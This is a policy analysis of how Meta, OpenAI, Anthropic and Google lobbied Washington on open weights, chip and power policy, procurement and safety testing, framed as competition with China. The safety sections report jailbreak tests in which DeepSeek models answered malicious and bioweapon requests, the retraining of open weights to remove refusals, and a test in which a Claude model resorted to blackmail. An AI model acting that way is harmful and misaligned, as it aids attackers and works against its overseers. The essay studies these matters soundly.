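Anyone who downloads a published model benefits from the computing used to train it. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. That is more than 11 times the estimate for DeepSeek's V3. Even if chip controls kept a Chinese company from buying enough chips to train this Llama model, the company could still download it.

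Meta argued that controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. The reasoning is that developers with little money will build on whatever capable model is free. If the best free model is Chinese, their software will depend on Chinese technology and may carry political values from China. Meta wrote that controls would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests", according to Carvão and colleagues. Meta also said that open models lower prices and let companies build AI products without the computing infrastructure needed to train a large model themselves.

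Part of this argument was hard to deny after R1, because a strong Chinese model was already free to download. An American ban on open weights could not remove R1 from the internet and would have left developers with fewer alternatives to it. The claim about a lasting standard is weaker. Replacing one downloaded model with another is much easier than replacing a country's phone network, and users can retrain a model to change its behavior, as Microsoft did with R1.

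Meta had made the case in its 2024 submission to the Commerce Department, before R1 existed. It also argued there that developers should choose their own place on a "spectrum of openness", as The Decoder noted, and said that it had sometimes withheld tools because it considered the risks too high (Meta, 2024). So Meta accepted that publishing a model could be dangerous, but wanted developers to decide whether to publish.

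The filing also exaggerated the disagreement between Meta and its opponents. The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Anthropic asked for limits on "certain model weights" without saying these should include open models. The more direct threat to Meta was the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that would have given the government clearer authority to control exports of AI models. Congress never passed it.

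### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. They used a 13-billion-parameter version, small even then, to build a tool to process military intelligence and answer questions based on it. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that ban in China.

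Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the news showed why Congress needed the ENFORCE Act. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* warned that the bill could effectively prohibit American developers from publishing weights. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the bill more narrowly, as authority to control models that would make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to develop. The foundation argued that Meta, by lobbying against such a bill, was tacitly admitting that it planned to release models with military uses and knew China's military would use them immediately.

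This last step goes too far. A company can oppose a broad power because officials might misuse it, without intending to release the models that the power was meant to cover. But the think tank was right that Meta could not choose who used a model after publishing it.

Clegg opened Llama to American defense agencies three days after the Reuters story. Fortune (2024) doubted that Meta could have arranged so many partnerships in a few days, but thought the company was partly motivated by the kind of criticism that followed the story. Meta's filing the next March proposed using open models for American national security work but, as Platformer pointed out, did not mention the Chinese military's use of Llama.

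Chinese companies had been using Llama as well. In 2023 the startup 01.AI built its first model on Llama's published architecture, though it trained the weights itself. When DeepSeek released R1, it included smaller versions made by training Llama and a model from Alibaba on R1's answers. Meta's technology was spreading as the company had said it would, but some of the benefit went to China, the competitor Meta was warning about.

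Publishing weights can make c in the earlier arithmetic negative by saving Chinese developers time. The saving was probably largest in 2023, when they had few good models of their own. By 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba had models at least as good as Llama, so a new American release would have helped Chinese developers less. The Reuters case is evidence that Llama reached the Chinese military, but only weak evidence that it gave the military something it could not soon have obtained in China.

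An export control on published weights would also be difficult to design. Just Security pointed out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would defeat the purpose of open access. It recommended judging models one by one. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but cannot take it back afterward.

### The Action Plan and OpenAI's open models

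The administration sided with Meta. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, described them as strategically valuable and let developers choose between open and closed release. Semafor reported that the plan also recommended a better financial market for computing power, similar to commodity markets, to help smaller developers get access to chips. Semafor called this a "more the merrier" approach and contrasted it with Biden's attempts to contain China by limiting American technology.

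On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model could run on a single high-end chip and came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on reasoning tests. Altman said OpenAI wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

In March, Lehane had called the choice between open and closed AI "a false choice" and argued that any controls on weights should also promote American models over Chinese ones. But he had also proposed prohibiting China from "accessing democratic AI systems", and OpenAI was now offering such a system to anyone with an internet connection, under a license that allowed nearly any use. It kept its most capable models closed, so it could still charge for them while competing with DeepSeek for developers who wanted a free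 model.

### Meta's retreat and return

Meta was becoming less certain about openness. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". On July 30, 2025, a week after the administration endorsed open models, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Fortune (2025) connected this caution with his warnings about the risks of superintelligence.

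Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its model weights closed. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in spring 2025, and the company was spending heavily on a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group announced its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, according to remio, and kept the weights closed. Jewish World Review wrote that Meta had begun to prioritize proprietary models it could charge for.

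Meta said in its March 2025 filing that government controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the global standard. Washington imposed no such controls, but Chinese developers still moved ahead in open models. Meta contributed to this by holding back its best model for commercial reasons.

Zuckerberg changed course again on August 10, 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that can run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). In a 6,500-word essay accompanying the release, he again presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

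The essay's policy requests were different, since no one had banned American open models. Zuckerberg complained that American developers had to follow many more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and said that policy "must reduce this additional friction", according to WDEZ. OpenAI had made a similar argument about copyright the year before. Zuckerberg also wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported.

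A one-month delay would reduce an American lead of around six months to about five. When a company publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers can use the model as soon as American developers can, so a faster release might win Meta more users without widening the American lead in capabilities. Zuckerberg's point about a month is stronger for open models alone, because American open models were trailing Chinese ones and developers could choose a Chinese model while they waited.

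Zuckerberg said in 2025, according to Benzinga, that chip limits had required extra engineering effort from DeepSeek. This supports part of Anthropic's case for chip controls, but he opposed restrictions on models. The two positions are compatible, and they suit Meta, which buys chips and gives some of its models away. Nolan suggested that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that is behind loses less by giving a model away, and doing so puts pressure on competitors that sell theirs to lower their prices.

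By then the dispute over weights had moved to Chinese models in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help in competing with Chinese open-weight models or with large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta had itself made Muse Glimmer by distillation, but from its own larger model. The Next Web (2026) reported that in July Zuckerberg had called a ban on advanced Chinese models "not an effective solution" and said America should find out where it was behind and fix that. Microsoft and Nvidia also supported open weights. Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit from a free model from any country.

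## Electricity, public money and government contracts

The companies disagreed about chip exports but mostly agreed that data centers needed more electricity and that the federal government should use more AI.

### How much power the companies wanted

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could supply roughly 800,000 homes. Some data centers now exceed a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Microsoft's Fairwater site will use more power than Los Angeles.

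In March 2025 Anthropic estimated that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by the same year, which is the amount 40 million homes use. Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) put both figures a year later. It estimated that a training run would need two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028, and that the American AI industry would need at least 50 by 2028. A handful of companies with training runs of five gigawatts each would use 20 to 25 gigawatts, and running finished models for customers would take about as much or more.

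Forecasts of data centers' power demand vary widely. Anthropic cited a 2023 forecast that the world's AI data centers would need 14 to 19 gigawatts in 2028, and a later forecast of 117 gigawatts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Google told the White House that data center demand might rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide from 2024 to 2026, a figure it took from a research firm's year-old article. Google also called a lack of new energy supply the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term.

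Neither company's filing cited competition with China as a reason to expand the electricity supply. Anthropic warned that developers might move abroad for cheap energy, to authoritarian countries that could steal or seize their models, and its footnotes referred to the Middle East. Lehane did cite China, arguing, as he also did to Brunswick Review, that investors' money would go to Chinese-backed projects if America did not move fast.

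### OpenAI's list

Lehane's filing contained the most requests. He wanted a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to speed up power lines, fiber-optic cables and gas pipelines. He also proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits. Projects there might get a national security waiver from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve.

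Lehane also asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets it put certain orders first in line, for the gas turbines, transformers and switchgear that data centers need. Data centers would get their equipment sooner, but factories wouldn't be able to make any more of it, so a utility replacing old equipment would wait longer. The law also allows the government to pay for new factories, which would address the shortage itself.

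The claim that American rules cause delay is better documented for electricity than for state AI laws. Anthropic's July paper reports that new American transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, and that connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years. It reports that construction permits in China typically take three to six months. The American delays are far longer than the American lead in AI, and they do not affect Chinese developers.

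But a late power line delays American AI only if developers cannot get electricity some other way, and OpenAI was already building gas and solar plants beside its data centers. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity limits American computing power more than anything else does, while Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Even if CSIS is right, setting deadlines and hiring more reviewers would be a better first response to a delay of several years than waiving the review.

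### The "electron gap"

OpenAI made China much more prominent in its next submission. On October 27, 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added only 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

The two main figures are sound. According to Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*, which uses official Chinese data, China's total capacity grew by 14.6 percent to 3,348 gigawatts. The increase was therefore

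3,348 − (3,348 ÷ 1.146) ≈ 427 gigawatts

A second official figure gives nearly the same result. Xinhua's *Renewable energy accounts for 56 pct of China's total installed capacity* (2025) reports 373 gigawatts of new renewable capacity, 86 percent of all the capacity China added, so the total was about 434 gigawatts. For the United States, *Solar, battery storage to lead new U.S. generating capacity additions in 2025* (2025), from the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, gives 48.6 gigawatts, slightly below Lehane's number.

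Lehane also wrote that America contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%", right after giving China's share of global electricity growth. The 12 percent is correct as a share of the 429 gigawatts China added. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper from the month before, gives 12 percent as America's share of global growth. That cannot be true of capacity, because if 51 gigawatts were 12 percent of the total, the whole world would have added 425 gigawatts, less than China alone. The global shares probably refer to electricity demand rather than capacity.

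Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and solar and wind made up 357 of China's new gigawatts. Solar panels produce nothing at night. Enerdata reports that China generated 4.6 percent more electricity in 2024 than the year before, or about 414 terawatt-hours. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is

414,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 47 gigawatts

China added 427 gigawatts of capacity, but its average output rose by only 47 gigawatts, partly because some of the new plants opened late in the year. American additions also consist largely of solar panels and batteries, so measuring average output instead of capacity shrinks both countries' figures and still leaves China far ahead.

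### What power capacity shows about AI

China builds power plants much faster than the United States, but the figures do not measure how much of the new electricity goes to AI. China also needs power for factories, air conditioning and electric cars, and Lehane gave no estimate of the share its data centers use.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote that the United States dominated the construction of AI computing clusters, with almost three-quarters of the world total in May 2025. Anthropic noted in its July paper that America accounted for almost half of the electricity that data centers use worldwide, although China generates more than twice as much electricity overall. Chinese developers were short of chips, and spare electricity is little use without chips to run on it. In the newsletter post *AI's bottleneck is power*, ruima added that relying on domestic chips gives Chinese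 AI a power problem of its own.

The electron gap is therefore better evidence of a future Chinese advantage than of one in 2025. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, or Washington lets China buy enough American chips, cheap and plentiful power could become a large advantage for China. The case for more American electricity thus depends partly on chip policy, because a government that expects its chip controls to hold has more time to build power capacity.

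### The dispute over loan guarantees

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop" or guarantee for the loans that pay for AI infrastructure. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* quotes her as saying this "can really drop the cost of the financing".

A government loan guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing because taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower cannot. OpenAI's Stargate plan called for spending $500 billion on ten gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion per gigawatt. If a company borrowed the full $50 billion for one gigawatt and a guarantee cut its interest rate by two percentage points, it would save $1 billion a year. The public would carry a considerable risk. Dataconomy put OpenAI's planned spending on data centers and computing at $1.4 trillion and its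 annual revenue at about $20 billion.

Friar withdrew the idea after criticism, as AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reported. Altman then wrote on November 6, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

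OpenAI's own documents make this denial look narrow, because the company had already asked for guarantees that it could have used, though not for itself by name. In March, Lehane backed "government offtake and guarantees" (offtake means a promise to buy), along with loans and tax credits, in a passage about how expensive data centers are to build. In September, the company supported loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and said these would reduce "financing costs for AI companies". Chips are among the largest costs of a data center.

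The tax credit in Lehane's October letter could have been worth even more. He wanted Congress to extend a credit for chip factories to cover AI data centers. Congress had raised that credit to 35 percent in July, so if the full cost of a $50 billion data center qualified, the public would contribute $17.5 billion.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked the White House whether it planned to "prop up" AI companies. She was right about the tax credit, but she also wrote that OpenAI wanted grants or guarantees under the Defense Production Act for its data centers. Lehane's October letter had requested that support for manufacturers of materials and grid equipment. He justified the request by citing China's distortion of the markets for copper, aluminum and rare earths, a more specific China argument than most.

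David Sacks wrote on the day of Altman's post that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that America had at least five major frontier model developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good answer to a company that presents its financing as a national concern, because the American lead does not depend on one company. The industry did not lack money either. The Carnegie Endowment expected the largest American technology companies to spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Cheaper loans would have increased demand for transformers and turbines that were already scarce.

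### Selling to the government

A cloud service usually has to pass a security review called FedRAMP before a federal agency can use it. Lehane wrote in March that this took 12 to 18 months, while commercial reviews took one to three. He wanted a faster path for AI tools from companies that met certain criteria, which might include being incorporated in the United States and having their own model in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would easily have met both. He also suggested temporary waivers so that agencies could test products with real data about a year sooner.

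Google also asked for faster approvals and wanted agencies to accept one another's reviews. It urged the government to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to act against licensing terms that tie products together. Google had complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's cloud licensing six months earlier, but it did not name Microsoft here. Anthropic made the broadest proposal, asking the government to find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video and add AI to it.

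OpenAI also wanted the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data. These models would do work that might have no commercial market, such as analyzing satellite images. In October, Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centers for defense and intelligence agencies. He said this would free the government from the constraints of the largest cloud companies, which already sold it classified computing.

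In the opening letter of OpenAI's March filing, Lehane used competition with China as a reason for the government to buy AI. He wrote that China was progressing toward "ambitious targets for AI adoption across its public administration, security, and military", and that American agencies should therefore adopt AI as fast as private companies do. He treated using AI as a separate race from developing it. A slow FedRAMP review does put American agencies at a disadvantage in that race, because it delays them by about a year and doesn't apply to Chinese ministries.

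It is less clear what the government loses in that year. A country can meet an adoption target without processing tax returns any faster. Anthropic gave more useful reasons, including shorter backlogs at the Social Security Administration and better health care for veterans. An official can check those results without knowing what China is doing.

Security reviews also protect the government from China. In 2023, Chinese hackers read emails at the State and Commerce Departments through Microsoft's cloud service, which had already passed federal review. The breach supports Lehane's doubt that long reviews add much protection, but it also shows how much harm a missed weakness can cause.

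The companies soon offered their models to federal agencies for little or nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots for $1 for a year. Google charged 47 cents per agency. The next month the GSA cleared agencies to use Meta's Llama, which was already free. The Pentagon's contracts were much larger, worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

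At a price of $1, the budget is no obstacle, and the seller can make its product part of an agency's daily work before anyone negotiates a full price. If a million federal employees later kept a subscription at $20 a month, the government would pay $240 million a year. Agencies could limit the risk of depending on one seller by using several suppliers and keeping their data in formats they can all read, as Google recommended.

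### What the companies got and what America built

The administration granted many of these requests because the president could act on them without Congress. The AI Action Plan called for a grid that could keep up with AI and told agencies to give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier models. On the day he released the plan, Trump signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that offered large projects faster environmental reviews and federal land. It also told the Commerce Department to start a financial support program that could include loan guarantees. The order raised the possibility of guarantees for data centers more than three months before Friar did.

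By October, Lehane was praising a faster version of FedRAMP. He also welcomed the Energy Department's request for standard national rules on connecting large electricity users to the grid. A transmission act and a wider tax credit still needed approval from Congress.

Household electricity bills then became a concern. In March 2026, a year after OpenAI had asked for public credit, Google signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. Corio (2026), in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, wrote for Google that energy was the biggest constraint on growth and that America had to expand its supply to "remain the world's innovation leader".

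EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that the United States added 53 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and that developers planned to add 86 in 2026. Such plans tend to slip. The agency had expected 63 gigawatts for 2025, and if 2026 falls short by the same proportion, the total will be about 72, still well below the 100 a year that Lehane wanted.

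Solar, batteries and wind make up 93 percent of the capacity planned for 2026, though batteries only store electricity. Lewis (2026), in *EIA*, reported in September that developers expected to add nearly 83 gigawatts of renewables and storage over the next 12 months while fossil fuel capacity fell. But Congress had cut short the tax credits for solar and wind in July 2025. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, found that developers canceled 13.1 gigawatts of clean power projects in 2025, continuing a rise in cancellations that began after 2022, and that new gas plants faced a turbine shortage. China built its lead in new capacity mostly with solar and wind, so restoring the credits would have been an obvious way to narrow the gap, but Lehane's October letter did not ask for this.

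NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reported in 2026 that companies had planned 12 gigawatts of American data center capacity for the year, and that nearly half faced delays or cancellation. Anthropic's original target required about 17 gigawatts a year for three years, so even the full 12 would have fallen short. American developers still kept their lead over China, which suggests that the 2027 deadline was less critical than Anthropic had argued. The shortage may still get worse. In its auction for 2028–2029, PJM, which runs the country's largest regional grid, fell 6.8 gigawatts short of the capacity it needs for reliable service, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026).

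NYU DRI blamed the data center delays on a shortage of electrical equipment, with waits of four to five years for transformers. China is the largest producer of that equipment.

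## Safety presented as national security

Most of the requests described so far would have helped the companies' business, but government testing of AI models could hurt it, because a bad result might delay or prevent a release. Companies also had to raise safety with an administration that disliked the subject. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and Platformer thought the companies had understood his message. Anthropic still asked for testing, but presented it as a way to protect the United States from China and other adversaries.

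### Three older aims in new terms

Anthropic had followed its own "responsible scaling policy" since 2023. Under this safety policy, it tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger protections as those abilities grow. In its March 2025 filing, Anthropic asked the White House for measures that overlapped with much of this policy, but gave different reasons for them.

Developers evaluate models to find out what harm the models could do. Anthropic presented this work as national security testing. It wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model, "foreign or domestic", for "national security uses and misuses". The word "uses" extends the purpose beyond safety, since a test showing that a model can break into computer networks would interest American intelligence officers as well as safety officials. Under Anthropic's proposal, the standards agency NIST would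 design the tests with the companies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Companies came to present misuse mainly as a threat from adversaries. Safety researchers usually worry about anyone who might abuse a model, including a lone terrorist. Anthropic still mentioned "bad actors", but it stressed that the government had to understand these systems "particularly as China advances its efforts" to build models with military uses. An American who wants to make a pathogen is just as dangerous whichever country leads in AI, so this risk is a reason to test models regardless of what China does.

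The third aim was to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the weights are the product of computing power that export controls deny to some countries, so stealing them would undo the controls. It wanted classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, new security standards for data centers, and encryption that protects weights even while a model is running.

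This is the most convincing of the three, because stolen weights would help a Chinese developer directly and guarding them takes American developers little time. Anthropic also seems to have held this view before Trump returned to office. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the top two security levels in the 2023 policy required protection against theft by states. He said competition between the United States and China was a large part of the company's thinking at the time. He also said a thief could run a stolen model without much difficulty but would find it much harder to develop the next one from it, which would limit the damage.

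### The DeepSeek R1 test

Anthropic cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that the government needed to test models. It told the White House that in early evaluations R1 had answered "most biological weaponization questions", even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. It did not say how many questions it had asked, who judged the answers, or whether the testers had used DeepSeek's own service or downloaded the weights. It also gave no scores for other models. Anthropic had good reason to keep the questions secret, but it could have published the number of questions and the scores without helping anyone build a weapon.

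Amodei told ChinaTalk that answering the questions required information that people could not find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said R1 had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". That is a stronger claim than "most", but both could be true if R1 left some questions unanswered because it lacked the information.

A test like this measures whether a model is willing to answer, but a model can answer every question and still be useless to a terrorist if it gets the biology wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not show "direct national security-relevant capabilities". Amodei did not think any model of the time was literally dangerous in this way, but said models might be later that year or the next.

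Refusals also offer less protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Anthropic made this point in its 2026 paper on competition with China. A government therefore needs to know what an open-weight model can do. Anthropic was asking for tests of this, and that request was better than the example it chose to support it.

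The same 2026 paper includes a comparison with American models, which the filing lacked. CAISI, the U.S. government's testing center, tested R1-0528, an updated version of R1, using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anthropic also reported that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

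OpenAI drew a more political conclusion from the same weakness. Lehane (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property, and said this reflected the Communist Party's attitude to American property rights. He offered no evidence that the Party had influenced the models' behavior. DeepSeek, a young company hurrying to release a model, may simply have spent less time on safeguards.

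Using a Chinese model to argue for testing has a further problem. American officials can usually examine R1 or its successors only after DeepSeek has released them, when it is too late to keep them off the internet. They can require tests before release only from developers subject to American law. Such a requirement would delay American companies but not Chinese ones, so the argument from competition with China, applied strictly, would count against it.

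### What Anthropic kept and what it left out

Anthropic repeated two of its older requests almost unchanged. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's testing agreements with companies. It also wrote that developers like itself "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. This was a commitment to regulation, but Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. It first wanted the government to be able to produce and weigh that evidence. In the same passage, Anthropic reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of bioweapons development.

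Anthropic also asked the administration to encourage companies to disclose more about how they develop, test and protect their models.

Anthropic discussed what adversaries might do with powerful AI but barely addressed loss of control, the danger that an AI system will act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. This is striking because Anthropic told the White House to expect systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027, which would work alone for days or weeks and could operate laboratory equipment and robots. It came closest to addressing the danger in the last of its eight proposals on laboratory security, which called for a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models" (models that act on their own).

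When Anthropic's summary of the filing appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a reader complained that it contained "nothing about accident/systematic risks". The reader wanted the company to admit that AI could go wrong even if nobody tried to misuse it, and compared the missing measures to seatbelts and speed limits.

Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, compared the company's presentation of safety as national security to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. The comparison works for misuse, since the government would have been testing for bioweapons whatever the stated reason. But testing whether a model can help a terrorist does not show whether it will obey its developers, so the comparison fails for loss of control.

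Anthropic chose not to discuss loss of control in this filing, though it was evidently willing to do so in public. When ChinaTalk invited Amodei to advise DeepSeek, his main advice was to take concerns about AI autonomy seriously. His June 2025 op-ed in The New York Times described a test in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail.

### How the other companies would have tested models

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by the largest developers, sent its own filing. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table compares the Forum's testing proposals with those of three members.

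| Filer | Who would lead the work | Would testing be compulsory? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | NIST and the national security agencies | Yes, if evidence of critical risks appears | Learning what American and foreign models can do |
| OpenAI | A single office under the Commerce Department | No; companies that join get protection from some state laws | Protecting national security without slowing innovation |
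| Google | The Commerce Department and NIST | No | Using the government's expertise and avoiding repeated tests abroad |
| Frontier Model Forum | NIST, the national laboratories and other government experts | No | Managing risks to national security and public safety |

All four companies wanted the government to work on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and none listed loss of control as a risk to test for. Only Anthropic left open the possibility of a legal duty.

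Google began its policy section by complaining that AI policymaking had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", but it had a commercial reason to want good tests. A developer that passed its own government's tests could sell in other countries without repeating them, an arrangement Google called "test once, run everywhere". This makes sense because it would save time and few governments know enough about nuclear or biological weapons to test AI models for those risks. But the buyer's government would have to trust secret tests by a foreign government that wants its companies to export more. Google proposed the arrangement only for "aligned countries", so a country such as Indonesia would have to decide whether to accept American tests, Chinese tests or both.

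Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) is the best evidence that companies could ask this administration for safety testing without citing China as the reason. It does not name China or DeepSeek, and it mentions foreign models in only one sentence, which argues that more testing would improve awareness of how others could use them. It refers repeatedly to "safety" and recommends closer work with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's. A joint organization takes less political risk than a company acting alone, but the Forum's members were largely the same companies.

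### A lead as time for safety

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei presented chip controls as a way to keep the United States ahead. He explained in a later ChinaTalk interview how he thought a lead would also make AI safer.

He argued that neither country would dare to slow down if the two were level. He called the objection that safety laws would let China jump ahead "absolutely correct", and proposed using export controls to widen America's lead. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said, suggesting that America could then spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

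In its 2026 paper, Anthropic set a goal of a 12 to 24 month lead. Six months of safety work would reduce that lead to between six and 18 months. But in late 2026 the actual lead is probably about six months, so the same safety work would use up all of it. Amodei's plan therefore depends on chip controls working much better than they have so far.

The argument that a lead over China gives companies time for safety also depends on domestic law. A company two years ahead of China may be only two months ahead of an American competitor, and so still under pressure to hurry. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies could solve this problem because a single law can bind them all. The lead gives Congress time to pass such a law, but it does not make companies use the time for safety. In its filing, Anthropic asked for a binding duty only if more evidence appeared.

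Amodei was open to limited cooperation with China. He thought that treaties or shared goals might make things "10% safer" and that governments should pursue that improvement. He thought broader cooperation would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he told people who wanted to pause AI development that producing this evidence should be their first task.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

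On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". The remark was awkward for Anthropic, which three months earlier had made national security its main argument for testing.

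The center's new tasks gave each company something it had asked for. CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact with the government, much like Lehane's "front door". It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum wanted. It would also look for back doors in foreign models, and it would resist burdensome foreign regulation, one of Google's chief concerns.

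MacKenzie described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvão (2025), who had led the Harvard study of the comments, saw it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness.

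Both were partly right. CAISI went on to test DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, and its work with Britain on Kimi K3's hacking ability was more useful than most public estimates of the gap between the US and China. But a center that concentrates on "demonstrable" risks will tend to neglect dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, such as loss of control, the clearest example in 2025. The government's safety testers at CAISI also had to assess "the state of international AI competition".

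The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept CAISI's role in testing frontier models. It also backed research into interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), AI control (how to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries) and resistance to attacks. Anthropic praised all of this and said the plan should have done more to make developers report on their safety tests. Control research addresses the risk of losing control of AI more directly than anything Anthropic had requested in its March filing. The administration supported this research even though it disliked talk of safety, which suggests that the filing could have been bolder.

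### Limits on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had already barred people in China from using its services, but Chinese companies could get around this through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025) extended the ban to any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operated. It also feared that they would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

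Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) more precisely called it the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of who owned them. It also reported that the policy could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then several billion dollars, so a loss of $300 million, for example, would have been noticeable but affordable.

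The policy shows that Anthropic would give up some money for its views on China. Few of the other requests in these filings required anyone to do that. The policy did less to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models. In May 2026 Anthropic was still complaining about their large-scale distillation and wanted the government to act.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

None of this convinced David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that Anthropic was on the administration's side. On October 14, 2025, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit one's own company. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

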